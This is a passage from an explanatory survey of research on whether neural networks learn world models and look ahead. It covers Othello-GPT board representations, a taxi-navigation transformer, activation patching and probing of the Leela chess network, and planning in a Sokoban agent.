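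The simpler encoding also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors per position. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector left 0.02. They also found a linear representation of which discs the latest move had flipped, and editing it cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. This representation describes the effect of an action that has already happened.

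The network's model of the board doesn't account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete correct board, and this became more common toward the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the board model in endgames still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors per position. The network seems to use both the board model and shortcuts.

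### A board computed by local rules

Othello-GPT appears to update its representation of the board largely with separate rules for particular squares, whereas a person would use one general procedure that works in every direction from every square. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, in a neuron that earlier researchers had found. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule can be wrong because the move at A4 may have captured discs along a different line, in which case other parts of the network have to correct the error.

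Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its activation from the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs just flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one pattern of discs that makes a given move legal. For moves on the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal.

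The tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what the trees describe. A collection of local rules describes a large part of Othello-GPT, but not all of it. In over 90% of the targeted positions, the probability did not fall that far, so something else also supports those moves. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 do not fit a compact rule, and Singh and colleagues cite separate work on circuits that track changes of ownership across the game without such rules.

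The neuron for A4 takes an action and part of a state and outputs part of the next state, so it is a small piece of a transition model, stored almost like a table entry. An outside program could use Othello-GPT as the simulator in a search by appending a candidate move to the list and reading the resulting board from the activations. Training did not encourage the network itself to search this way, because it used random games and rewarded predicting legal moves rather than winning.

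### Seven language models and a figure of 99%

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello moves. They report that all seven reach "up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. The paper's tables contain no measurement of probe accuracy, so this figure may not be comparable to the 99.6% above.

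With the full set of random games, every model's next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

For their other main result, Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another. They fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's on the same games, then measured how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. The similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. This is weak evidence that the models represent the board correctly. The models had trained on only 20,000 games, and the closest match, between BART and Mistral on random games, was between two models that chose illegal moves 32% and 34% of the time. Two networks could also resemble each other because both represent the move number. The study adds evidence that many kinds of language model can learn the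 rules of Othello, but because it did not edit the activations, it adds little evidence about whether they use a board to apply those rules.

### Chess text and mazes

The Othello experiments grew out of earlier work on chess. As Li and colleagues recount, Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained language models on chess moves written as text. The models predicted legal moves accurately, and the pattern of their predictions suggested that they tracked the board, but the researchers did not examine how the models represented it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) lists later studies that found representations of the state inside a chess-playing language model and inside transformers that solve mazes. One of the maze studies, by Spies and colleagues (2025), also used interventions to test whether the representations affected the output.

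Probing for a chess position and probing for a maze need different controls. A list of chess moves doesn't include the positions of the pieces, so a probe that recovers them has found something the network computed. A maze-solver usually receives the whole maze as input, so a probe that reads off the walls may only be finding a copy of that input. Probing for something the input doesn't give directly, such as which squares connect to the goal, is more informative. Leela also receives the board as input, which is why researchers looked inside it for future moves instead.

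### A map learned from taxi directions

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that checking whether a model's predicted next moves are legal is a poor test of a world model. Their example is a game like Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that gives every column the same probability, whatever is on the board, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

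Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N, NW, E". The starts and destinations came from real taxi rides, but the researchers computed the routes. They trained one transformer on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. The first found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

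The researchers then tested whether the networks treat two routes alike when both reach the same intersection and have the same destination. They had the network generate 30 continuations of the first route. The pair passed only if every direction in all 30 also had a probability above 1% after the second route. They also tested whether the network could identify which continuations were legal from one state but not the other, given two different states.

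They also forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Test | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice for next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Routes to the same state treated alike | 10% | 5% | 50% |
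| Continuations that separate two states recognised | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route examples average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly two-thirds of routes would have no detour. When Vafa and colleagues used that rate and made each detour the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, 66% of its routes were valid. The network therefore seems to have recovered from hardly any detours.

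Stored routes are a serious alternative to search as an explanation for how the network could find shortest routes so well. A shortest route also contains the shortest route to its destination from every intersection along the way. The 2.9 million training routes therefore supply about 110 million examples of a correct turn, for only 21 million possible pairs of current intersection and destination. The coverage must be uneven, because taxi rides cluster in some areas, but many of the test routes counted as new probably lay inside longer training routes. A table with one of eight directions for each pair would take 63 million bits, or about 4% of what the network's 89 million parameters can hold at 16 bits each. A forced detour would take the network off any routes it had stored.

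The same tests gave very different results for the two copies of Othello-GPT. When different move orders led to the same board, the copy trained on random games treated them alike in 98% of cases, and the copy trained on championship games did so in 0%. The second result is harder to interpret, because different openings may indicate different styles of play, and a model that imitates human players well could reasonably predict different moves from the same board.

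### What was wrong with the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk network was far from recovering the street map. Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of that network, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and found a good map in them. They averaged the activations for each intersection over the times the taxi was there. At 99.6% of intersections, comparing the current activations with these averages gave the right location at least 90% of the time.

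The network also used the location to choose its moves. In one test, the taxi was one move from its destination, and the researchers edited the activations to place it at another intersection that was also one move from the destination but in a different direction. The network then chose the right move from the new location in 93% of 200 cases. It chose that move in none of the cases without the edit, and in 8% when the edit used the vectors of random intersections.

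Two further tests examined the streets connecting the intersections. First, the researchers inserted the vector for an intersection, supplied a move, and checked which intersection's vector grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. Second, they trained a probe for each direction to predict where that move would lead, including moves the taxi never made. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. The first test is better evidence of a transition model because the network does the updating, whereas a probe might predict some moves correctly by learning a general shift such as "one block north".

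The network chooses among the legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi drove that way. When they removed it, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. The experiments show that the network has a detailed map and a usable transition model, but that its navigation depends heavily on the heuristic of taking a legal street that points toward the goal. They do not rule out some look-ahead as well.

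According to Beckmann and colleagues, this network made many of its errors on the earlier tests because it lost track of its position late in long rides that were still far from their destination. Such rides hardly ever occurred in training. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes from the same-state test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes gave the correct shared intersection, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. In a separate run, they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which lowered the score from 98% to 17%.

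This is partly because the test is strict. Each pair is tested on 30 continuations of 40 turns, which makes 1,200 checks, and the pair fails if any check fails. If the checks were independent, a failure rate of 1 in 1,700 would produce a score of about 50%, which is the random-walk network's score.

Strengthening the correct position signal after each move raised the same-state score from 52% to 69%. In the detour test, it raised the share of successful rides from 63% to 72%. Losing the current position thus explains part of the shortfall, but most of it remained.

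This defence covers only the networks trained on random walks. In the shortest-route network, the same method located the taxi reliably at 12.7% of intersections, and the probes for where moves lead were right 23.5% of the time. This network was the best at finding shortest routes, but its map was poor, so the conclusion of Vafa and colleagues still holds for it.

### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the term so that experimenters can check it. Let w be the state of the world and α(w) the input that the network receives. Split the network in two, so that f₁ turns the input into activations and f₂ turns those activations into the output. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

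φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Here φ simplifies the world directly, for example by listing the owner of each square, and g is a probe. The equation requires the probe's output to match the simplified world. The experimenter must choose both functions from a class fixed in advance, such as linear functions for g, because a complicated enough probe could compute the board on its own.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases:

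- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the same information from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output.
- It is *causal* if it determines some varying aspect of the output. Formally, there is a function φ₂ with h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)), where z stands for the activations and h picks out that aspect.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think is the most we can expect from a general-purpose language model.

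In Othello, whether a square is occupied fails the first condition because it is a linear function of the move list. Which player owns the disc on a square is a better test. The edits to the board are the evidence for the causal condition.

The definition allows the equations to hold only approximately, so a network can meet it and still rely partly on heuristics. A network that satisfies the equations well but imperfectly has a world model that explains part of its behaviour, and the paper that proposes the definition cites Othello-GPT as an example. How close the approximation must be depends on the purpose. A probe that is right on 99.6% of squares would get all 64 right on only 77% of boards if its errors were independent, and in Othello one wrong disc can change which moves are legal.

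The definition covers states but not the effects of actions, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave to future work. They note that a model used for planning in reinforcement learning has to include both. A network can therefore meet every condition and still lack a model of how actions change the state, which a search needs.

### From a readable state to a usable transition model

A tester can sort the possible results by what they establish:

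| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the state no better than from the input or an untrained network | No evidence of a learned state |
| The probe clearly beats both controls | A readable state |
| Editing the state changes the output as the rules require | A state that the network uses |
| A probe reads where moves not yet made would lead | Readable transitions |
| After the tester sets the state and supplies a move, the correct next state appears in the activations | A usable transition model |
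| Editing the represented outcome of a possible move changes whether the network chooses it | Look-ahead |

A test for a usable transition model should cover many combinations of state and move, including some that never occurred in training. The random-walk taxi network comes close to this standard, and researchers have found part of a transition model in the Sokoban agent. Othello-GPT uses an internal board state and has some rules for updating it, but in experiments on it, researchers edited the board and read off the legal moves without checking whether a further move would update the edited board correctly.

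Only the last result in the table connects a world model to the choice of a move. Suppose a taxi can go north or east, and both streets point equally toward the goal. The tester edits the network's representation of what happens if the taxi goes east, so that east leads to a dead end, and leaves the current position and the compass unchanged. A network that looks ahead should switch to north, while one that follows a compass should be as likely to go east as before.

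## Finding future moves inside a chess network

Since Leela gets the whole board as input, Jenner and colleagues searched its activations for future moves. Leela computes the score of each possible move from the final activations on just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the move's *target square*). This led the team to guess that earlier layers might also store future moves on their squares.

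In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The team counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice, even though no piece arrives there until the third move.

### Choosing the puzzles

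Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play, which had to be at least three moves long. In a blog post about the work, Jenner recalls that early results on such puzzles were noisy, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of them.

Jenner and colleagues therefore tried every puzzle on Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. They discarded puzzles in which it gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded puzzles in which Leela gave any of these moves less than 50%, because an experimenter can't tell which future squares to examine when Leela fails a puzzle, since there are many wrong lines and only one right one. They also required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the third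 move can't be predicted if the reply is uncertain.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Cruz (2025) reused these puzzles in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* but reports stricter cut-offs of 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply. Jenner and colleagues chose their cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles, without checking which values gave the best results inside Leela.

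### Changing one piece

When the team patched in activations from another random puzzle, many parts of the network seemed to matter. So they used a program to make a few hundred altered versions of each board, each with one pawn added, one pawn removed, or one non-pawn piece moved.

The program kept a version only if Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's preference for that move hardly changed. This excluded obvious changes, such as a new pawn that attacks the target square. It also excluded versions that improved the player's position, such as by letting the player take the enemy queen. From the remaining versions, the program picked the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. Such a change makes the original best move fail for a reason that a weak network does not detect.

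### Patching one square at a time

The experimenters copied the activations for one square at one layer from the network's run on the altered board into its run on the original, then recorded how much the network's output for the correct move fell. With 64 squares and 15 layers, there are 960 such patches for each puzzle.

In the knight puzzle, the altered square was h6. In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect because the two inputs differ only there. In the middle layers, patching h4, where the rook will give mate, had the largest effect. In the late layers, it was g6, where Leela is about to move the knight.

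The same pattern held on average over the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. Excluding that square, the first move's target and the altered square, the largest drop from any square in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

The log odds of a move with probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A move at 50% has odds of 1 to 1. Lowering its log odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, so the probability falls to 0.153 / 1.153, or 13%. A drop of 0.55 would instead lower it to 37%. For a move that starts at 90%, the same drops would lower the probability to 58% and 84%, respectively.

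This is a demanding test because it compares one square, chosen in advance, with the most damaging of about 60 others. The result is good evidence that Leela's choice depends on information stored on the third move's target square. The second move's target square showed no comparable effect, and the team is not sure why. The opponent's best reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or hiding it may not make the first move look worse.

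### How the information reaches the first move

Information on h4 can affect a knight move to g6 only if some part of the network carries it there. The team patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

For each board, an attention head has 4,096 attention strengths, one for every ordered pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest strength was for information passing from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. Setting this one strength to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50% to about 18%. Setting the other 4,095 strengths to zero all at once had a much smaller effect. L12H12 therefore seems to carry information "backward in time", from a later move to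 an earlier one.

Other heads seem to compute the third move's effects. The researchers inspected attention tables and found 22 heads that mostly link squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook makes the third move, information about the move's effects should spread from its target square through the rook heads. The researchers blocked that route but left the link to the rook's starting square, so that Leela could still represent the move itself. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which had lines that continued after the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

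### What the probe adds

Patching shows that the third move's target square matters, but not that its activations identify the move. To test this, the team trained a probe with the same form as an attention score. Let h_t be the activations on the first move's target square, which the experimenters take from Leela's output, and h_y those on some other square y. The probe gives y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t),

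where training sets the matrices U and V, and it predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it was right in 92% of puzzles that its training had not included.

The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time, so even an untrained network passes on enough information about the board for a probe to do better than guessing. This baseline varies with the task, so each probe needs its own. In Cruz's experiments, probes on a random network predicted the first and second moves notably better than later ones.

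A probe that does better on Leela than on a random network doesn't prove that Leela represents the third move as a move. A trained network might represent attacked squares and pinned pieces, and a probe could combine these into a prediction that Leela never makes. A stricter baseline would be a trained chess network that fails these puzzles. If a probe predicted the third move nearly as well from that network, the 92% accuracy would be weak evidence about what makes Leela stronger. The patching results avoid this problem because they measure Leela's own output.

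### Whether the filter biases the sample

The filter selects puzzles on which a large network does better than a small one, but these puzzles may not need look-ahead. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters as Little Demon 2 and could do better by storing more patterns. The filter also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. In those puzzles, cutting the single entry in L12H12 even did less damage than cutting all the others.

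This bias limits how far the findings extend, but it cannot easily explain them. The filter uses only the two networks' outputs, and nothing in it favours puzzles in which the third move's target square matters to Leela's internal computation. The safe conclusion is that Leela uses information about future moves in some hard tactical positions. Jenner says the mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

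The more important limit is that each experiment follows only one line of play. A network might examine a single promising line and, if it fails, choose a safe-looking move by heuristic, which would be look-ahead but not search. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but the team had only anecdotal evidence. The team also did not work out Leela's algorithm, though others have largely done so for a Sokoban agent.

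### Fifth and seventh moves

Cruz extended the experiments to longer lines and found that the results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. He sorted puzzles by which moves share a target square. In a puzzle labeled 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight puzzle. In 123, all three moves land on different squares. Head L12H12 mattered much more in 112 puzzles than in the other types. In types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect.

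The same three-move patterns occur later in a line. Cruz compared how much Leela's first move depended on the target square of the last move in each pattern:

| Last three moves of the line | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last move's target |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
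| A, C, C | The player takes the piece the opponent just moved | Weak |

This order held when the last move was the third or the fifth, and partly when it was the seventh. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances rather than having learned a separate rule for each. However, L12H12 was more important in lines that end in mate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, was more important in lines that don't. A fully general look-ahead procedure should not depend so much on where pieces land or how the line ends.

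Cruz concludes that Leela can process positions up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh move is thin. Patching that move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. The 2,200 seven-move puzzles also passed a looser filter, which accepted puzzles where the weak network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, but only in some types of puzzle.

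### Two lines at once

Cruz wanted to test whether Leela compares lines, so he looked for positions where it gave two first moves at least 30% probability each and gave high probability to the moves that followed in both lines. The two first moves and the two third moves had to land on four different squares, and neither line could be a quick mate. Only about 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

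For two lines, A and B, patching the target square of B's *third* move often raised the probability of A's *first* move, and vice versa. So Leela holds information about the later moves of both lines, and disrupting one line favours the other. L12H12 seemed to carry information from later moves back to earlier ones within each line separately.

This result comes closest of all the chess experiments to showing search, but it isn't conclusive. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering B's probability raises A's. If both are at 45% and a patch halves B's odds relative to every other move, A rises to 58% without any step that compares the two. Comparing moves only through their final scores would still count as search if the network got each score by working out where the line leads, but two stored patterns competing for the same output would give the same result. The samples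 were also small, with between 36 and 111 puzzles for each type in the detailed results.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and suppressed these features one by one to find out which ones support each candidate move. The chains of features behind different moves ran largely in parallel.

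In one position, White could checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the error to features that gave too much weight to a defensive problem involving White's pawn on g2. Correctly looking one move ahead would have shown that the queen move ended the game. Evidence that a network scores several moves in parallel is therefore not enough to show that it works out where each one leads.

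### The multi-move-pattern objection

According to p.b., all the evidence from Jenner and colleagues fits a network that has learned multi-move patterns. In the knight puzzle, Leela might have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Training would then add exceptions for positions where the move fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4.

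A network with this pattern must represent whether h4 is available. Damaging that information would make the knight move less likely, and a probe could find the rook's destination. Patching and probes can show that Leela has the information and uses it, but not whether a general procedure produced it. If training never included a mate that a bishop could block, a network using the pattern would still favor the sacrifice in a new position where a bishop could block the mate. A network that followed the line to the end could apply what it learned about blocking ordinary checks, and would reject the sacrifice.

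Jenner replied that memorised patterns and general algorithms are two ends of a continuous range. A network could learn the pattern only for these exact squares, or also for their mirror image. It might learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6, which would apply to pieces other than the knight. What it learns about the blocking bishop could apply to one square, the whole h-file, all rook mates, or attempts to trap a queen. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because the same attention heads matter in many different positions.

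The blogger accepts that there may be no sharp boundary between look-ahead and pattern recognition, but regards every example on Jenner's scale as pattern recognition. To the blogger, look-ahead means stepping through a line of moves and evaluating the resulting positions, which works even for combinations unlike anything in training. People do both. In a fast game, the blogger would check the pattern's conditions and instantly play the knight sacrifice, but says that real calculation takes effort.

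Cruz's results partly support each side. The mechanism works at the third, fifth and sometimes seventh move, so it is broader than a stored mating trick, but it depends on the type of puzzle, which makes it narrower than the procedure p.b. describes. Cruz says he can't determine whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

### An experiment that could separate them

p.b. proposed a test that requires control over the training data. Train a network both to choose moves and to say whether a position contains a forced mate. Remove one tactical motif from the examples of forced mates, but leave it in the examples of good moves. The network would still learn to play the right moves. If it looks ahead, it should follow those moves to the end and recognise the mate. If it relies on patterns, it has never connected this one with mate, so it should fail.

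Jenner thought the network would probably still recognise the mate if the motif was narrow, but he was less sure about a broad motif, such as all mates on the back row. He also expected better generalisation if the two outputs shared most of their computation. In that case, a success could mean only that both outputs relied on the same stored pattern.

Removing a combination of familiar elements from *all* the training data would avoid this problem. An experimenter could, for example, remove every position in which a bishop can block a rook's mate, and every position about to lead to one. The data would still include rook mates that nothing can block, and bishops that block ordinary checks. The test would use pairs of positions that differ only in whether a bishop can reach the blocking square. A network that looks ahead should play the sacrifice only when it works, while one that relies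 on the pattern should play it in both positions. A second network of the same design, trained on the full data, would show how well such a network can do when the combination is familiar.

Repeating the test with increasingly wide gaps in the training data would show roughly where a network falls on Jenner's scale. The experimenter should also repeat the patching on the new positions. If the third move's target square still controls the choice there, the mechanism itself has generalised. Tests on outputs alone are less informative. For example, the 270-million-parameter transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* found good moves in puzzles unlike its training positions, but either look-ahead or a sufficiently broad pattern could explain that.

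### Right in the middle layers, wrong in the output

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined failures in the same network. They used the *logit lens*, which shows what move a network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In a tournament between versions of Leela cut off at different layers, the version that stopped after layer 11 reached a rating of 1117, compared with 2268 for the full network.

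In some puzzles, the correct move had the highest probability in a middle layer but not in the output. In one, the correct move is a rook sacrifice on g4. Its probability was 88% after layer 10 but only 12% in the output, where a safer rook move ranked higher. Sandmann and colleagues call such cases "forgotten puzzles". Using the weak-network filter, they found 8,648 of them, about one for every three puzzles that Leela solved. They counted a puzzle only if Leela could find the rest of the solution after being given the correct first move.

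The network still showed signs of look-ahead. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect, and cutting the single entry in L12H12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. A stricter test used 5,597 puzzles. In 86% of cases, patching the third move's target had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares.

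These results show that look-ahead was active, but not that it produced every correct answer in the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues tested 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting the entry in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries. Cutting a similar entry in another head as well raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These two figures are lower bounds, because the information may travel by other routes.

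Heuristics probably produced some of the other answers. The middle layers favour aggressive moves, and 77% of the correct moves were checks, so a preference for checks would put the right move first in some layer without any look-ahead. With 14 intermediate layers, some correct moves will also rank first in at least one layer by luck, so testers who use the logit lens should also count how often a *wrong* move ranks first in a middle layer and then loses that rank.

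### What pushes the solution out

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe moves. To measure this preference, they calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change the scores for king safety, threats and similar features, using formulas from Stockfish 8, an older chess program. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

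They then steered Leela against this preference by adding a vector at layer 13, just before the final layer, that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the share that Leela solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. Leela newly solved 519 of these puzzles and failed 129 that it had solved before. Random vectors had a much smaller effect.

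On the ordinary puzzles, the steering solved 62% of those that an earlier layer of Leela had solved but its final output had not. It also solved 34% of those that no layer had solved. A general push towards aggressive moves helps with puzzles because so many of their solutions are sacrifices. The gap between 62% and 34% is therefore better evidence than the 71.7% alone that a preference for safe moves was suppressing solutions.

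Leela's estimate of the chance of winning adds a complication:

| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Average chance of winning, before the first move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Average chance of winning, after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

Leela's low estimate before the move in the forgotten puzzles is weak evidence that it didn't look ahead. We might expect a higher estimate if Leela had fully worked out the win, but Sandmann and colleagues explain that this output predicts how games turn out under Leela's kind of play, so it should be low when the network is unlikely to choose the winning move. When they averaged the estimates after every legal move, weighted by Leela's move probabilities, they got 23.0%, close to the estimate before the move.

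The training objective does not explain the errors either. On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search that Leela learns to match gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The preference for safety probably works well in ordinary games and carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

### From a wrong move to a mechanism

A network can give a wrong answer even when its look-ahead worked. Suppose look-ahead finds the right move in 80% of hard puzzles and later layers override a quarter of those solutions. The network scores 60%, the same score it would get if look-ahead worked in 60% of cases and nothing overrode it. Plotting accuracy against length of mate wouldn't separate the two kinds of failure either. Finding look-ahead in a network also doesn't show that its output will follow the result.

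When a network fails a look-ahead test, the tester should check whether the correct move ranks first in any earlier layer, and whether it loses that rank when the tester damages the information about later moves. If both are true, look-ahead contributed to the solution and something later in the network overrode it. If the correct move never ranks first and the squares involved in later moves have no unusual effect, the failure is much stronger evidence that the network did not look ahead along that line. The network may still have looked ahead along a different, losing line, which these tests would miss because the tester has to know in advance which squares to examine.

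## Tracing a whole planning process in a Sokoban agent

The experiments on Leela show that information about later moves affects its choice, but not how the network computes those moves. Researchers know much more about DRC, the recurrent agent that plays Sokoban. They have found where it stores its plan, shown that changing the plan changes its behaviour to match, and traced much of the process that builds the plan to particular weights. This is the most complete account of learned planning in any network of similar complexity.

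The agent's layout makes this easier. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them with *convolutional kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new numbers from the current numbers of that square and its neighbours. The same weights apply to every square. The agent runs through its layers three times before each move, and researchers call each pass a *tick*.

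### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues found in 2019 that the agent solved more levels if they made it stand still for a few steps at the start. The board didn't change during these *thinking steps*, but the agent kept processing it. When Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024, six thinking steps let their agent solve an extra 4.7% of levels. The extra steps helped most on levels with longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

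The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most circles start within the first five steps, and six thinking steps eliminated about three-quarters of these early circles. When the experimenters replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually made the same moves afterwards. Walking in circles therefore seems to be a way of getting more computation before a move that can't be undone.

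A gain from thinking time is still weak evidence of search. A kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, so information about a distant wall may take several ticks to arrive, and a heuristic that depends on that wall would also improve with time. The agent also has a faster route that sends a summary of the whole board to every square. For this and other reasons, Taufeeque and colleagues doubted that slow-moving information explained the gain, but they could not rule out heuristics that take several steps to compute. The gain also didn't correlate with the number of states that A* must expand to solve a level.

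Bush and colleagues designed a more specific test. A corridor has one target at its entrance, and another target and a box at its far end. A second box stands beside the entrance. Pushing this box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward, but it seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The experimenters used 80 levels at each of four corridor lengths and counted the thinking steps that the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

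| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The agent needed one more thinking step for every four additional squares. We would expect this if the agent extended a path square by square from the far end of the corridor, but also if a simple warning signal spread at a constant speed. So the experimenters still had to find out what was spreading.

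### Reading the plan from each square

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. For any square, one predicts the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto the square, and the other predicts the direction the agent will next push a box off the square. The possible outputs are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers come from what the agent does in the rest of the game. The simplest probes take only the square's 32 numbers as input and have 160 weights, so they have little capacity to compute a route themselves.

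Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, a probe that always said "never" would have high accuracy. The experimenters therefore used the F1 score, which is high for an answer only if the probe finds most of the squares where it applies and is seldom wrong when it gives it. These are the averages over the five answers, where 1 is perfect:

| What the probe sees | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
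|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3×3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A 3×3 patch of layer 2 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The raw board is an easy baseline to beat, because a single square or small patch doesn't show where a route leads. The comparison shows that the agent has computed its future moves and stored them at the squares where they will happen, but not how it computed them.

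The experimenters also checked whether the agent stores its plan as a timed list of moves, such as "left in one step, up in two". Probes for this list did only slightly better when given a whole layer than when given the raw board, so the plan is a map of arrows instead.

### Watching the plan form

To see how the arrows develop, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 ticks, in 1,000 games. The board stayed the same, but the F1 scores rose over the 15 ticks, meaning that the arrows came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. A closer match alone doesn't show that the plan improved, but the agent also solves more levels after thinking.

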